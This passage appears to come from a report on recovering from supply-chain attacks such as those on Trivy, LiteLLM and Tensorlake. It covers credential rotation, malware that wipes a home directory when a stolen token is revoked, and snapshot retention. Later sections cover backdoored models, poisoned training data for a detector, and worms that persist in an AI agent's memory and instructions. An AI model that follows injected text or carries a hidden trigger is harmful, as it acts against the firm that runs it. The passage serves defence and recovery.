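### A new pipeline

LiteLLM stopped all releases after the attack and, six days later, on 30 March, published version 1.83.0 from a redesigned pipeline. Returning to a clean release would have left in place the pipeline the attackers had used to get in.

Dholakia and Jaff planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments. This addresses the most important weakness, because a malicious scanner would no longer be able to read the publishing credentials. They also began replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones, pinning the tools in the pipeline by hash, and adding a cooldown before upgrades. The company now signs its Docker images so that users can check where they came from.

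Pinning Trivy by hash would probably have prevented this attack. But the company would still have had to update the scanner eventually, and isolation limits the damage if a later update is malicious.

### Replacing credentials while an attacker still has access

Trivy's developers had tried to shut the attackers out before LiteLLM was affected. They disclosed the first break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but Aqua Security later found that they had missed some, which left the attackers with access.

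Replacing credentials gradually may have made this worse. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* points out that the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. Suppose an attacker has two keys, A and B, and key B can read the firm's password store. On Monday the firm replaces A and puts the new A in the store, and the attacker uses B to copy it. On Tuesday the firm replaces B, but the attacker still has a working copy of the new A.

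Mondoo says only that this could have happened. Aqua Security's explanation is that some credentials were never replaced, which would be enough to account for the later attack.

Trivy's team found the malicious releases and began removing them within about three hours of the attack on 19 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that at 03:26 UTC the next morning, after the first clean-up, the attackers again pointed the "latest" label on Docker's registry at malicious content. On 22 March they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

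Docker recommends revoking all credentials at once and issuing replacements only afterwards. In the example, the firm would cancel A and B together, so the attacker would have no key to read the new ones. However, every build and deployment stops until the new credentials are in place. A firm can shorten the interruption by keeping an up-to-date list of its credentials and where it uses each one.

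The list has to include everything the malware could reach, even if there is no evidence that anyone took it. For the Trivy malware, that meant cloud keys, database passwords, private keys for websites and virtual private networks, and cryptocurrency wallets. The owner of a wallet has to move its contents to a new one.

After a compromise, the firm should log every user out as well as change passwords, because changing a password does not always end existing sessions. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* describes a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, that was on sale in criminal markets for seven weeks before attackers used it to poison 32 Red Hat packages.

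Criminals may use stolen credentials much sooner. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for building voice agents. Endor Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), thinks the group most likely used a Telnyx publishing token that the LiteLLM malware had stolen. If so, PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM did not protect Telnyx, because the attackers already had its token.

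### When revoking a token triggers more damage

Malware in the Tensorlake package made quick revocation dangerous. Tensorlake provides isolated environments for running AI agents, and developers install the package to connect to it. The malicious version, 0.5.144, ran during installation on the developer's machine, outside those environments. According to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes after its release.

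The malware installed a program that repeatedly checks whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the owner revokes the token, the program runs code supplied by the attacker. Mishcon de Reya says this code is designed to wipe the user's home directory, which contains most of a person's files. The Hacker News says only that the code is likely to be destructive.

Attackers had used the same trap in May 2026, in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which also published malware with genuine signatures. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, Infinum's account of its own response, explains that the program checked the token every 60 seconds. Revoking the token immediately, which is normally the right first step, would have wiped a developer's home directory.

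The firm therefore has to remove the monitoring program after preserving the evidence and before replacing the credentials. SANS and Mishcon de Reya both recommend removing it before revoking anything. Uninstalling the package is not enough because, according to the security company Akamai, the May version also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, a popular code editor, and those additions remain after the package is gone.

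This order leaves the attacker with a working token for longer. That may be acceptable for an hour if the token can only read one private repository, but it is much harder to accept if the token can publish a package that thousands of companies install. The firm could first remove the account's permission to change repositories or publish packages. In the Tensorlake version, the program checks only whether GitHub still accepts the token, so reducing the account's permissions should not trigger it. The firm would have to confirm this for the version it has.

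If the firm can't limit the token, it may be better to revoke it at once and risk losing one machine's files. That choice is much easier if the firm has a recent backup that the machine can't reach. A temporary build server may have no files worth saving.

Disconnecting a machine can also be risky. SANS considers it safe for the August malware, but other malware may react differently. The worm SANDWORM_MODE, for example, contained an inactive function to destroy files if the worm could neither spread nor send out data. If the infected machine is virtual, the firm can pause it, which stops all programs before any can react, and copy its disk.

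### Which backup to restore

Suppose the firm takes a snapshot (a full copy of a machine) every midnight. Malware enters on Monday at 09:00, and the firm discovers it on Wednesday at 21:00.

| Snapshot | Contains the malware? | Work lost by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 00:00 | No | 69 hours |
| Tuesday, 00:00 | Yes | Not usable |
| Wednesday, 00:00 | Yes | Not usable |

The last clean snapshot is Monday's, taken nine hours before the malware arrived. Restoring it loses all work from the 69 hours after it was taken. If the firm keeps only the two newest snapshots, it has already deleted Monday's and has no clean one left.

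A firm can also restore malware if it misdates the break-in. If the attacker got in before Tuesday's snapshot was taken, but the firm's earliest evidence is from Tuesday afternoon, the firm will probably restore that snapshot and the malware with it.

Taking snapshots more often helps only if the firm also keeps more of them. With hourly snapshots, the last clean copy would be from around 09:00 on Monday, so the firm would lose about 60 hours instead of 69. But if it still kept only the newest 24, they would cover just one day and all contain the malware.

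How many snapshots the firm needs depends on how long an attacker might go unnoticed. In the example, the malware was there for 60 hours and two midnights passed. If it had arrived late in the evening, three midnights would have passed, and the firm would have needed four daily snapshots to be sure of a clean one. For an attack like the one on Trivy, with about three weeks between the first theft and the malicious releases, it would need more than 20. Keeping daily copies for a week or two and weekly copies for several months would be cheaper than keeping daily copies for the whole period.

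The firm might not lose all 69 hours of work. It can copy documents and source code from the infected machine's disk, as long as someone reviews them as text before any program opens or runs them. It should not copy back programs, installed packages or settings.

A clean snapshot still contains the old passwords and the weakness the attacker used. The firm has to replace the passwords and fix the weakness before reconnecting the machine, or the same attack may work again.

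### Restoring the model

Altered weights can be hard to notice, so the firm should compare the hash of each model file with the hash it recorded when it approved the model. It should do this on a clean machine, because malware could make the infected one report the expected hash. It should also check the smaller files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the template that arranges messages for the model and any adapters (small sets of extra weights from later training).

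If a file's hash doesn't match, the firm can replace the file with its own approved copy. If all the hashes match but the model behaves differently, the cause is probably elsewhere, for example in the model's standing instructions or memory.

A matching hash doesn't show that a model is safe if it already had a backdoor when the firm first downloaded it. More training may not remove the backdoor, and ordinary tests may not show whether it is gone, because the firm doesn't know what triggers it. For a small firm, replacing the model with one from a different source is safer than trying to repair it.

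A detector that the firm trains itself is easier to restore. Suppose attackers planted mislabelled files in the March training data and the firm finds out in June. The firm can return to February's version, the last from before the poisoning, remove the compromised source's files from the training data, and retrain on the rest. It should remove even the files that look harmless, because a few planted examples may be enough to make the detector miss one particular program.

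Some damage may remain after the firm removes the source's files. If the firm used the March, April or May versions to label new files, some of those labels may repeat the planted error, so it has to discard them or have someone check them. It should also check the store of old examples that it replays during retraining, because any planted files left there would be used again each time.

February's version will miss some malware that has appeared since. While the firm retrains the detector, it could run February's version alongside the poisoned one and block anything that either flags. February's version can still catch the program that the attacker trained the poisoned version to miss, and the poisoned version may detect newer malware. This would not work if the attacker's aim was to make the detector block harmless software, because the false alarms would continue.

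Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples, by adjusting its weights instead of fully retraining it. The firm must know which examples to remove, and it still has the same difficulty testing for a hidden trigger afterwards. If full retraining takes a few hours, as it may for a small detector, unlearning saves too little time to justify the doubt about whether a trigger remains. It is more useful to the developer of a large language model, who might otherwise have to repeat months of training.

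### Restoring an agent's instructions and memory

An agent can reinfect itself from its own notes. Restarting the small firm's agent, or reinstalling its software while keeping its instruction files, would not remove a worm like the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

The firm should replace the agent's standing instructions, scheduled tasks and list of MCP servers with copies that a person approved before the compromise. Memory is harder to restore because it changes constantly and some of it is useful. If each memory entry has a date and a label showing where it came from, as Zha and Wang propose, the firm can delete everything that untrusted text influenced after the compromise. Without labels, the firm should restore a copy of the memory from before the compromise, even though it will lose later notes.

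Searching the memory for the worm's exact words is not enough, since an agent may have summarised them in different words. The firm also should not ask the infected agent to clean its own memory, because the agent would have to read the malicious text and might follow it.

The repositories the agent worked on also need checking. StepSecurity found that the Tensorlake malware added settings files to repositories it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. The malware could therefore infect a new laptop when a developer downloads the firm's code and opens it in either tool. Someone should inspect the settings files in a plain text viewer before that happens.

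If several agents exchange messages, cleaning them one at a time may fail, because an infected agent can pass the malicious text back to one that has already been cleaned. The firm should close the shared channels, clean all the agents and delete the malicious messages before reopening the channels.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

To deal with actions that reached other people, the firm first needs a list of what the agent did after the break-in and how the stolen credentials were used. The logs of outside services, such as the email provider, GitHub and the cloud company, are the best source, because malware may have changed the logs on the infected machine.

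Even where the firm can't undo an action, it can reduce the harm. It can withdraw a malicious package, but it has to warn the people who already installed it. The Tensorlake malware tried to republish every package its victim had permission to publish, so a firm has to check all its packages, including those it hasn't changed for months. If the agent sent false instructions to a customer, the firm should tell the customer which messages to ignore. If an attacker published private data, the firm can ask for its removal but should assume someone has a copy.

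Warnings about a compromise should go out on a channel the attacker doesn't control. During the LiteLLM attack, bots flooded the public discussion of the malware on GitHub with spam. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the attackers also used the maintainers' accounts to close the discussion. Someone who looked there for advice might have thought the problem was over. A firm should decide in advance where it will post warnings, and protect the account it will use with credentials it doesn't use for anything else.

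### Verifying and reconnecting

Aqua Security removed the malicious releases on 19 March, but the attackers returned three days later, which is a reason to wait before declaring an attack over. Before reconnecting a system, a firm should look for accounts, tokens, scheduled jobs and publishing permissions that it didn't create, since any of these could let an attacker return without the stolen credentials.

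The firm can then reconnect the system in stages, starting with parts that can't publish or deploy anything. For example, the coding agent could first work on a test repository, then read the firm's real code, and only later regain permission to change it. The publishing system should come last because a mistake there would affect other people.

The firm should also keep a record of attempts to use the old credentials. An attempt with a revoked key may come from a forgotten program, but one from an unfamiliar address suggests that an attacker has the key and is still trying to use it. An unfamiliar use of a new key is far more serious, because it means someone has got in since the firm replaced the keys or never left. In that case the firm has to isolate the system again and look for an earlier entry date. The gap before the attack on Red Hat's packages was seven weeks, so it makes sense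 to continue these checks for at least two months.
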